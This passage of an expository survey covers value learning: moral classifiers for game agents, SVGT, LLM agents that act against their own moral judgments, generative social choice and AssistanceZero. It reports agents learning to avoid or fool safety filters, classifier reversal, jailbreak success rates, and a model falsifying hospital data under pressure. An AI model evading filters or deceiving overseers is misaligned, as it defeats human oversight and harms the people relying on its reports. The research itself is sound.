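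No agent got far enough to test properly whether steering by the moral classifier lowers an agent's score, though the results seem to show that it barely does. Every agent collected less than 4% of the remaining points. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games with few unnecessary immoral actions, still averaged 14.12 on the immorality measure, so a more capable agent would reach puzzles where it had to choose between behaving well and making progress.

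### Penalising the choice or changing the reward

The last two rows of the results come from reward shaping, in which the program subtracts 0.5 from the agent's reward after each immoral action. The agent has to take such an action before it can learn from the penalty, and a theft worth 5 points still increases its total reward. But γ was twenty times as large as the reward penalty, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from when the penalty is applied. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that reward shaping has the advantage that it can take an action's consequences into account. For example, "I press the button" may look harmless until the game describes what the button did.

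Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared steering during training with steering afterwards. They used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a later benchmark of text games with labels for deception, killing, stealing and other violations. They first trained an agent to maximise points. Then, without retraining it, they mixed its action probabilities with those of a moral classifier:

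π(*a*) = (1 − α) *P*game(*a*) + α *P*moral(*a*)

At α = 0 the agent considers only points, and at α = 1 it considers only the classifier's output. The violation scores below are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Jiminy Cricket-style penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
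| Classifier added afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| Classifier added afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |
| Choices based on the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 |

Each agent with an added classifier targets one kind of violation at a time, so the killing column shows results for the agent that targets killing. At α = 1, this agent killed half as often as the random one but scored no more points. At α = 0.5, it lost nearly half its points and committed only slightly fewer violations than the agent penalised during training, which kept 93% of its points. Mujtaba and colleagues present their method as the better one, and it does give finer control over particular violations. For someone who also wants the agent to be good at its task, the penalty during training looks better, plausibly because the agent had time to find harmless ways of scoring.

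Adding the classifier after training is more flexible, since developers can quickly change α or replace the classifier. The same flexibility also makes it possible to worsen the agent's behavior. When the team reversed the classifiers' preferences on agents that had trained with a conscience, violations such as killing and deception rose close to the level of the agent trained only for points.

### Rare harms and frequent false alarms

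Mujtaba and colleagues tuned their classifiers to miss few violations. The classifiers caught 89.6% of violations on average, but this tuning also led to many false alarms. The classifier for killing detected 94% of killings, but its other reported scores imply that only about one in nine of its alarms was correct. Killings are so rare among the available actions that even a small error rate on harmless actions produces more false alarms than correct ones.

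The researchers accept this because an overcautious agent does little damage in a game. For the household assistant, the damage from overcaution depends on the action. A false alarm about throwing out yesterday's newspaper leaves some clutter, while missing the danger in throwing out the letters loses them for good. But a false alarm about phoning the owner would block the safest option. A single threshold for all actions ignores these differences, so designers would need to estimate how much harm each kind of error does, as in the earlier rule, where losing the letters counted as 20.

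### An agent that learns around its filter

An agent that continues to learn may change how it behaves around the classifier. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines how agents learn when a supervisor or filter replaces some of their actions. Q-learning, the method CALM uses, learns the policy that would be best if the filter did not exist. Methods that keep whichever policy earns the most reward can learn to avoid the filter, either by choosing actions that do not trigger it or by moving to situations where it interferes less. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

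Q-learning therefore looks safer, but it does not protect against bad actions that the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier flags "steal the brooch" but not "take the brooch", and both commands have the same effect. The agent learns that both are worth 6, and after the penalty only "take the brooch" is still attractive. As the agent learns more about which actions earn reward, the bad actions it still takes will increasingly be ones that the classifier fails to flag. This is overoptimisation, even though the agent has no intention to deceive. Developers would have to keep checking and labelling the actions the agent currently prefers.

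Removing the filter is also risky. The Q-learning agent in Langlois and Everitt's analysis never learns that theft is bad, so it would steal as soon as the filter was gone. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns more generally that an agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it.

### Harm spread over several steps

Even an accurate classifier of single actions can miss a harmful plan. The household assistant might put some old papers in a box, carry the box to the kerb and go back inside. Each action sounds harmless when described on its own, but together they leave the letters out for the recycling lorry to take in the morning.

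Control engineers define a filter more strictly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) starts from the largest set of states in which it is still possible to stay safe indefinitely. A perfect filter intervenes if and only if an action would take the system out of that set. Such a filter would let the assistant carry the box outside, and would intervene only at the last moment when someone could still rescue the letters.

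Such a filter needs a reliable model of what each action leads to and a definition of which states are unsafe. Engineers can often supply both for a robot arm. For the letters, the definition would have to include what the owner treasures, and a judge that learned this from data could make the same mistakes as before. The filter would still catch harm that builds up over several steps if the judge classified the final state as bad.

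### SVGT: a value module inside a language model

In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of a separate conscience to language models. They argue that when developers train values into a model, those values become entangled with everything else it computes, so an unusual prompt can disturb them. Their Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT) doesn't change the model's parameters, but adds a module that runs while the model generates text.

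1. An encoder reads the model's internal activations, at layer 20 of 28 in one of the models, and compresses them into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, *z*. One part of the encoder considers the text on its own. Another relates it to the prompt, because the same answer can be safe after one question and harmful after another.
2. A discriminator, which corresponds to Jiminy Cricket's classifier, turns *z* into a risk score *s*. If the score is above zero, the module calculates a change in *z* that would lower it.
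3. A further network turns this change into 5 to 10 "bridge tokens" and inserts them after the prompt. They are lists of numbers with no equivalent in words, but they influence each later word much as the words of the prompt do.
4. The module recalculates the bridge tokens after every five tokens of text, and blends the new ones with the old to avoid sudden jumps.

The change in step 2 is

Δ*z* = −η *s* **g** / ‖**g**‖²

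where **g** is the gradient of the score, the direction in which it rises fastest, and η sets the step size. A score of 3 and a gradient of length 2 give a step of length 1.5. Because the discriminator is linear and η is 1 by default, this is exactly the shortest step that would bring the score down to zero. The correction therefore grows with the predicted risk, whereas Jiminy Cricket subtracts 10 from every flagged action.

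Chen and colleagues tested SVGT on four fairly small models with HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that request harmful content. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The third column gives results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model itself on pairs of safe and harmful answers.

| Model | No guidance | Safety instructions in the prompt | DPO | SVGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
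| GPT-2 | 68.7% | 66.8% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 70.3% | 41.2% | 29.4% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.0% | 37.0% | 25.5% | 18.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.2% | 38.8% | 35.5% | 17.2% |

These figures are stronger evidence than the paper's "harmful scores", which come from SVGT's own discriminator. The researchers trained the bridge network to lower that discriminator's score, and the discriminator is also part of the system in use. HarmBench has a separate classifier, and three other judges gave almost the same results on a sample of 100 prompts. The reported refusal rates are less reliable, because a program counted phrases such as "I cannot". In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2 receives a request for help destroying a historical artefact and begins, "I cannot recommend it enough", which the paper counts as a refusal.

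Continual updating seems to help. A fixed set of inserted vectors, trained with the same safety loss, left Llama-3.2-3B with an attack success rate of 31.5%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations that the module had not trained on, SVGT cut the rate from 67% to 23%. The side effects for the same model were modest. It wrongly refused 16.4% of safe but sensitive requests, up from 14.8%, and lost two or three percentage points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Generation took 52–65% longer.

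The discriminator still fails in about 10% of cases, especially when role-play or several steps of reasoning obscure a request's purpose. That resembles the gap in Jiminy Cricket, although SVGT's judge receives far more context. SVGT also guides the text of a model's answers, whereas an agent that books, buys and deletes things raises the question of whether its actions follow its judgments.

### Language-model agents that know better

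A separate conscience may still be useful for a modern language model, even though the model already has considerable moral knowledge. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models with good scores on moral judgment can act destructively as agents when they face conflicting goals or social pressure.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this gap by giving a model the same situation twice. In one scenario, a hospital will receive a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including that of Dana, who enters the data. When asked what Dana should do, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose the honest figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

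Across the scenarios that passed the study's checks, OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment about one time in five, more often than in matching scenarios without the pressure. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed a gap between judgment and action, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same Llama base model, showed no detectable gap, so the later training seems to matter. The model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. Having it think about the stakes before acting reduced the gap.

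Written moral instructions can have a large effect, but the effect may not last. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine language models direct tractors harvesting a field. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually used 2 units. The instructions never mentioned how to treat animals, but one version told the models that their morality would count towards the score. Five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met when given that version, while all six killed more than 84% without it.

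Adding four lines about how the tractor works made several models kill more animals, even with the moral instruction in place. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from killing 4% of the animals to 39%, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 3% to 18%. A block of irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. The models avoided rocks almost perfectly, so they could use the controls.

These results strengthen the case for a check outside the agent. Developers could describe each proposed action to a fresh copy of the model, leave out the agent's role and operating instructions, and block any action the copy judges wrong. In the hospital scenario, this would stop the false entry. However, it would require an extra model call for each decision and would not correct the copy's moral errors.

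More reasoning would not necessarily correct those errors. In some of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, following a written approval rule harms someone who is not present. Thinking about the stakes still moved OLMo-3 towards obeying the rule.

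## Generative social choice: a language model inside a voting procedure

Delphi gave a single verdict even on questions that divide people. A system that respects such divisions needs to describe them, for example with a short set of statements that represents each opinion in proportion to how many people hold it. Suppose 100 residents write down what they want from their city. Sixty care mostly about housing, 30 about traffic and 10 about parks. A planner with time to read only 100 words should get about 60 words on housing, 30 on traffic and 10 on parks.

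Online platforms such as Polis and Remesh attempt something like this by having participants write statements and vote on one another's. The platforms can choose only statements that somebody wrote, and *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out that each participant evaluates only a small fraction of them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes addressing both limitations with a language model that writes new statements and predicts how much each participant would agree with statements they haven't seen. A voting procedure then selects the final set of statements, or slate.

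### Two kinds of question

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, proves guarantees about procedures, whereas nobody can prove much about a language model's answers. Fish and colleagues therefore divided the work. They assumed at first that the model answers perfectly, and proved that their procedure then produces a fair slate. Separately, they measured how well a real model answers. The procedure asks it only two kinds of question:

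- How much would this person agree with this statement? (a discriminative query)
- Which statement would most of this group support? (a generative query)

The standard of fairness is balanced justified representation. On a slate of five statements for 100 people, each statement represents 20 people. The slate fails if 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at, say, 5 or higher, while each rates the statement that represents them below 5. The other statement can be any possible statement, including one nobody has written yet.

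Fish and colleagues piloted the procedure on abortion policy, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and the written opinions of 100 US residents. On a seven-point scale, the model's predictions of people's ratings were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. A new sample of 100 residents then rated the five finished statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each. Eighty-four of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

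A slate that GPT-4o wrote in response to a single request scored 78 on the same measure, so the procedure improved satisfaction only slightly. The procedure's main advantage is its guarantee. The researchers also checked each slate for groups who would have preferred a statement from the other one. The largest such group had five people when they checked the procedure's slate and nine when they checked the single-request slate, both well short of 20.

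### Building a slate within a word budget

The original guarantee assumed perfect answers, which no language model gives. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), drops that assumption and lets statements vary in length, within a total budget of *B* words for *n* people. Each person controls *B*/*n* words, so with 100 people and 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters.

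1. Everyone starts in a pool, and the required level of agreement, ℓ, is the highest on the scale.
2. The program picks a maximum length that fits the remaining budget. It asks the language model for a statement of that length or less that as many people in the pool as possible would support at level ℓ. A more thorough version also requests candidates for every level above ℓ.
3. The program asks the model to predict how much each person in the pool would agree with each candidate. It picks the candidate with the most predicted supporters at level ℓ.
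4. If these supporters control enough words to pay for the statement, the program adds it to the slate. It assigns the statement to just enough of them to cover the cost, starting with those whose predicted agreement is highest, and takes them out of the pool.
5. If they cannot pay, the program tries another length. Once every length has failed, it lowers ℓ by one level and returns to step 2. It stops when the pool is empty.

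Counting each statement's length against the word budget keeps the slate proportional to how many people hold each opinion. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would give everyone a statement they like but would make opinion look evenly split. Under the budget rule, the nine get nine-tenths of the words.

### How errors weaken the guarantee

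Boehmer and colleagues describe the model's errors with four numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| β | Predictions of a person's agreement are at most β levels too high or too low | 0 |
| δ | Supporters of a generated statement may agree with it up to δ levels less than the program asked for | 0 |
| γ | A generated statement has at least a fraction γ of the best available statement's support | 1 |
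| μ | "Best available" covers only statements up to μ times the permitted length | 1 |

They included μ because GPT-4o often wrote statements well below the word limit. In symbols, if the program requests a statement of at most *x* words for a group *S* at level ℓ, the returned statement α* must satisfy

support(α*, *S*, ℓ − δ) ≥ γ × max support(α, *S*, ℓ)

where the maximum runs over all statements α of at most μ*x* words, rounded up.

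Their main result, Theorem 3.2, covers the thorough version of the algorithm when it tries every length from 1 to *B*. It states that the slate satisfies proportional representation up to (2β + δ, 1/(γμ)). This means that no group *S*, statement α and level θ can meet all three of these conditions:

- |*S*| ≥ (1/(γμ)) × ⌈*c*(α)*n*/*B*⌉
- *u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in *S*
- *u*ᵢ(ω(*i*)) < θ − (2β + δ) for everyone in *S*

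Here *c*(α) is the statement's length in words, *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s true agreement, and ω(*i*) is the statement the program assigned to them. Errors in finding well-supported statements increase how large a group must be to be protected, and errors about agreement increase the shortfall its members may face.

Suppose 100 people share a budget of 100 words, and a group of them would all rate a certain 20-word statement at 5 on a six-level scale. With a perfect model, the theorem guarantees that if the group has 20 people, at least one of them receives a statement that they rate at 5 or higher. Now let β = 1, δ = 0 and γ = μ = 0.8. The group must be 1/(0.8 × 0.8) = 1.5625 times as large, or 31.25 people, which rounds up to 32. The tolerated shortfall is 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 levels, so at least one of the 32 must receive a statement that they rate at 3 or higher.

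The theorem protects only one person in a group of 32, but it applies to every possible group. At most 31 people who would rate the missing statement at 5 can therefore have statements they rate below 3, because 32 such people would form a group that the theorem rules out. With a perfect model, at most 19 could be left with a statement they rate below 5.

Larger errors can make the guarantee meaningless. With γ = μ = 0.8, it doesn't cover statements longer than 64 words, because the protected group would have to exceed 100 people. If β = 2 and δ = 1, it allows a shortfall of five levels, the whole distance from 6 to 1.

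### Why the shortfall is 2β + δ

The proof shows that a badly treated group would have triggered an earlier addition to the slate. Suppose all 32 people in the example ended up with statements they rate below 3, and all 32 were still in the pool just before the required level fell below 4. At that stage, the program would have requested a statement of up to 25 words that people support at level 5. The model's answer is held to the standard set by statements of up to 0.8 × 25 = 20 words, which include the group's 20-word statement. The model must therefore return a statement with at least 26 supporters, since 0.8 × 32 = 25.6.

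Even if the judge underrated these people's agreement by one level, it would still predict at least 4 for each of them. The program would count 26 supporters, enough to allow 25 words, and would add a statement instead of lowering the required level. If it assigned that statement only to people outside the group, it would search again and the same argument would apply. At least one of the 32 must therefore have left the pool with a predicted agreement of at least 4 and a true agreement of at least 3, which contradicts the starting assumption. The judge's error counts twice because the judge can underrate the statement the group wanted and overrate the statement that one of them received.

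Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no algorithm using answers of this quality can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2β + δ. For example, when β = 1 and δ = 0, the members of a hidden group might rate some statements 3 and all others 1. A judge accurate to within one level could report 2 in every case, so the algorithm cannot identify the group's members or the statements they would rate 3. Whatever slate it chooses, some possible group would rate every statement on it 1.

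Asking more questions would not help, because every answer would still be 2. The judge is therefore a component of this design, and the lower bound proves that unlimited computing cannot always remove its errors. The generator is closer to a heuristic, because a computer that could score every possible statement of up to 100 words would not need a generator. With such a computer, the protected group in the example would shrink from 32 people back to 20, by the same reasoning as in the proof, but the two-level shortfall would remain.

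For errors in support and length, the bounds nearly match. No algorithm can reduce the required increase in group size below

(1/μ) × |*W*| / (|*W*|γ + 1)

where |*W*| is the number of statements on the slate. With γ = μ = 0.8, this gives 1.25 for five statements and 1.47 for 20, approaching the theorem's 1.5625 as the slate grows.

These are worst cases. Boehmer and colleagues also ran the algorithm on simulated populations of 60 people whose opinions they knew exactly. With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, the thorough version violated the error-free standard in 45 of 100 populations, and a faster version violated it in 65. The violations were usually much smaller than the theorem allows.

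### PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues then built a practical version called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which uses GPT-4o for both kinds of question. GPT-4o had trouble finding groups of people with similar opinions, so PROSE finds them with standard clustering methods and then has GPT-4o write a statement for each group. The model also tended to rate short, generic statements too highly, so PROSE subtracts points when a statement leaves out details of the person's opinion.

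The researchers used four datasets. Three each contained 80 patients' reviews of a drug. Two of these were about a birth control pill, with different mixes of good and bad ratings, and the third was about an obesity drug. The fourth dataset contained comments by 41 residents on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. The budgets were about 160 words, or two words per patient and four per resident.

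The table compares PROSE with four simpler methods by how many of 100 sampled statements revealed a violation of proportionality. The first method was a single request to GPT-4o for a proportional slate, with everyone's opinions included. The second was the same request without the opinions. The third grouped people by similarity and produced one statement per group. The fourth was a version of PROSE with five statements of any length.

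| Method | Birth control, even ratings | Birth control, uneven ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 19% | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| PROSE, five statements of any length | 31% | 34% | 20% | 22% |
| Clustering | 30% | 23% | 17% | 37% |
| Single request with opinions | 65% | 36% | 39% | 13% |
| Single request without opinions | 68% | 41% | 19% | 32% |

PROSE had the lowest rate on every dataset. Its average satisfaction score, between 3.4 and 3.9 out of 6, was 6% to 40% higher than the other methods' scores, although two of the 16 differences were not statistically significant.

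However, none of the patients or residents rated these slates. Instead, GPT-4o scored how satisfied each person would be, using a separate set of prompts that had it reason step by step. The researchers compared both of their GPT-4o judges with real votes by 51 Polis users. For 84% of users, each judge gave higher average scores to comments the user had voted for than to those the user had voted against. This test is fairly easy because it compares averages over five comments of each kind. When the researchers measured how strong each judge's preferences were for each user, the correlation between the two judges was only 0.13. Boehmer and colleagues took this as evidence that the evaluation was independent of PROSE, but it also suggests that at least one judge is poor at estimating how strongly people feel.

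The test for violations may also favour PROSE, because the 100 statements came from those PROSE generated during its own run. The test could have missed statements that a different generator would have found. But the researchers matched people to the single-request slates using the evaluation scores, which gave the single-request methods an advantage.

Some of the slates also read oddly. The one for birth control with even ratings has 14 statements, including two near-identical ones about side effects that subside and one that is just the word "Disappointing." The researchers explain that a short statement can win over a few people early on, leaving too few to justify the length of a longer statement that would have suited the whole group.

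### Nobody can vouch for β

The theorem does not cover PROSE as the researchers ran it, partly because they tried only 12 or 17 lengths to save money, instead of every length up to the budget. A bigger obstacle is that β must bound the error for every person and every statement the program might consider, while researchers can measure errors only on a sample. The average error of 0.93 in the abortion pilot does not establish β = 1, because many individual errors could be larger than 1. If a few predictions were off by three levels, β would be 3, and the tolerated shortfall would cover the entire scale from 0 to 6.

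The program chooses the candidate with the most predicted supporters, which favours overrated statements and so makes rare errors matter more. The theorem still holds only because it assumes a limit on every error. Developers who maximise a reward model usually know only its average error, which provides no comparable bound. If they knew that every score was accurate to within β, their top-scoring answer would also be at most 2β worse than the best one. Much of the theorem's strength therefore comes from its assumption about the judge. The voting procedure adds fairness between groups, which maximising an average score would not provide.

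Models newer than GPT-4o probably make smaller errors, and the theorem would apply to them unchanged. But even with a lower average error, a model could still predict poorly for a minority whose opinions are rare in the training data, and members of that minority would then be the ones with unsuitable statements.

Fish and colleagues suggest a more direct safeguard, which they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the finished slate and on statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation. Otherwise, they could fall back on a slate chosen from the statements people had voted on. The language model would then be a heuristic, because real votes would determine whether its slate was acceptable. The check would give participants more work and cover only the statements they had voted on, but it would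 not depend on β.

Such a vote is impractical for a chatbot that has to answer within seconds. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) consider a chatbot that consults simulated people before it answers a contentious question. They prove that the chatbot can approximately represent a large population by simulating a random sample of it and consulting a few of the simulations, perhaps 10 out of 1,000. The sample needs to grow only logarithmically with the population. The guarantee weakens as the simulations differ more from the people they represent. The experiments could not measure this difference because they tested only how well the chosen simulations represented the other simulations.

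### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is designed to find one statement that a whole group can endorse, rather than a slate of statements that may contradict one another. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

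Each participant writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second, the personalised reward model, predicts how each participant would rank them, and the program combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a rule for ranked-choice elections. The participants then rank a few of the top statements themselves and critique their favourite. The program produces revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

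People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though the mediators were trained participants, not professionals. Groups became less evenly divided, as the gap between the shares on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points. Groups that only read one another's opinions showed no such change. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to people's endorsement of the statements.

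The judge has less influence here than in PROSE, because participants rank the finalists themselves and can reject a poor one. But they never see the drafts that lost the simulated election, so an error in predicting one person's opinion may eliminate the draft that would have suited the group best. The 2026 paper warns that predictions may be less accurate for people from underrepresented groups or those who have trouble expressing their views. It suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. No theorem like the one by Boehmer and colleagues limits the effect of these errors.

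*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the explicit part of the Habermas Machine, the Schulze voting method, favours majorities. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements that everyone regards as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins. It would win even if the judge predicted every vote correctly, so the error lies in the voting rule. Tessler and colleagues found that the first round of statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching their average share of the group, and that critiques raised this to 0.36. However, these are averages and don't show that the minority is protected in every discussion.

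Chooi and colleagues propose a rule that gives each group veto power in proportion to its size. A group of 30% can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In the example, even a small minority could block the insult, because its members prefer all 99 other statements to it. In a test with simulated voters, a rule of this kind almost always chose statements that no group could block, while the Schulze method did worse. But the veto depends on which alternatives the language model writes. If the model wrote mostly insults, a small minority would not have enough better alternatives to block any of them.

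### Fair representation of poor opinions

Both designs aim to represent what people say, whether or not it is wise. If most patients blame a drug for symptoms it does not cause, most of the words in a proportional slate will repeat that mistake. A perfect judge would not help, because it would correctly predict that those patients agree with the mistaken claim. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed or harmful opinions may lead the Habermas Machine to produce such a statement.

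A slate can therefore show a value-learning system where people disagree and how many hold each view, but not which view to act on. Discussion beforehand might improve the opinions. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, Tessler and colleagues found that support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51% after participants used the Habermas Machine. They found no evidence that bias in the machine's statements caused the shifts in opinion, but the voting rule could not show whether the new view was better informed. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. Adding it could correct factual mistakes, though somebody would have to choose the experts.

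## AssistanceZero: predicting a person's goal inside a planner

A household assistant usually serves one person, who can watch it work, answer its questions and correct its mistakes. An assistance game is a mathematical description of this arrangement, and the standard definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward at every step:

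*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

Here *s* is the situation, *a*ᴴ is the person's action, *a*ᴿ is the assistant's action, and θ is what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and has to help while it is still learning which one is right.

### A reward that only one player knows

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if no machine were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way is often not best for the person. In their example, someone makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

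Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that sees two staples concludes only that θ is below 0.5. If it considers all such values equally likely, it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 points in their own production and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Because the players share a reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns, so designers don't need to reward teaching or learning separately.

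Sharing a reward should also remove a reason for the assistant to deceive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system gains whenever it fools a rater into approving a bad answer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that the reward in an assistance game depends on θ itself. An assistant that threw out the letters and told the owner they were safe might get a good rating, but it would still lose the 20 points.

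This argument works if the designers can calculate the true reward during training, as they can for a simulated task whose goal they chose. Nobody can calculate it for a real owner's wishes about old letters. If a learned judge supplies the reward instead, the assistant can get more reward by fooling the judge.

### Four predictions in one network

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with cubic blocks. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each holds one of ten block types, including air. The person can see a blueprint of the finished house, but the assistant sees only what the person does. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

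The assistant, AssistanceZero, plans with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero. In chess, the search can use the rules to determine what each move leads to and who has won. For AssistanceZero, what happens next depends partly on the person, and the reward depends on a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The network therefore has two extra outputs, or heads, to supply this missing information.

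| Head | What it predicts | How the search uses it | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which actions the search will favour | To decide what to try first | Heuristic |
| Value | Total future reward | To avoid simulating the whole game | Heuristic |
| Goal | The probability of each block type at each location in the finished house | To calculate rewards | Component |
| Human action | What the person will do next | To simulate the person | Component |

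At each point in the tree, the search picks the assistant action *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*h*, *a*) + *c* π(*a* | *h*) √*N*(*h*) / (1 + *N*(*h*, *a*))

where *h* is the history so far, *Q* is the average result of trying *a*, π is the policy head's probability, *N* counts visits and *c* controls exploration. The search then draws a human action from the fourth head and estimates the reward as

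*R̂* = Σ *p̂*(θ | *h*′) *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

where *p̂* comes from the goal head and *h*′ includes the simulated human action, since people's actions reveal what they are building. The sum runs over every possible house, but placing a block affects only one location, so the program needs only the probabilities for that location.

As in AlphaZero, errors in the policy and value heads would stop mattering with unlimited simulations, but the search would still rely on the other two heads. If the goal head predicts a porch where the person wants a garage, a longer search will find a better way to build the porch. AssistanceZero does not calculate goal probabilities from an explicit model of how people act. Designers could build a system that does, and a goal head would then only speed up the calculation.

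The simulator knows the blueprint, so training can compare the goal head's predictions with the true house. The quantity that training minimises is

policy error + 0.01 × value error + 3 × goal error + human-action error + λ × drift

where drift measures how far the goal head's predictions have moved from the ones it made when the program collected the data, and λ rises from 0 to 30 during training. Laidlaw and colleagues added this term because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. Without it, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25% to 18%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

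### When to build and when to wait

Suppose the goal head gives a probability *p* that a block belongs in a certain place. Placing it there has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, compared with 0 for waiting. The assistant should place the block if *p* is 60%, since the expected reward is +0.2, but wait if *p* is 45%, since the expected reward of placing it is −0.1.

If the goal head assigns a probability of 60% to blocks that are right only 45% of the time, the assistant will build them and lose 0.1 points per block on average. The search can't detect the mistake because it scores the action using the same 60%.

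Planning ahead can make waiting more attractive. Suppose the person's next move will show for certain whether the block belongs, and a reward one step later is worth 0.95 times as much, as in AssistanceZero. At 60% confidence, waiting and then building only if the block is right is worth 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, while building now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if mistakes are permanent. Building now would be the better choice only if the assistant were more than 95% confident.

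But players can break misplaced blocks, and removing one earns a point. Building now is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (−1 + 0.95) = 0.58, slightly more than waiting. The same planner would therefore place blocks while still uncertain but be cautious about throwing out letters, provided its model included that the letters cannot be recovered.

Waiting also has a drawback that this example leaves out, since the person may finish the job first. *MindZero* (2026), which tests a helper on a smaller block-building task, describes the same trade-off. Late help saves little work, but committing early to the wrong goal can incur a large penalty.

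### Results in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely without planning ahead. Assistants trained with each method worked with a simulated person on 1,000 houses not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
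|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO probably failed because an untrained assistant usually places blocks incorrectly. Early in training, it mainly learns that building loses points, so it ends up doing almost nothing. Also training the PPO network to predict the house did not solve this, which suggests that AssistanceZero's benefit came from using the predictions to plan.

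Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with a baseline assistant and with an expert human player, in varying order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the baseline and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others.

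The baseline network first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions and then to imitate a human assistant. It had only nine sessions of human assistance to learn from, while AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps with rewards based on the true blueprint. The result is good evidence that practice in an assistance game can produce a useful helper. It is weaker evidence against the usual way of training chatbots, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

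### Removing the search

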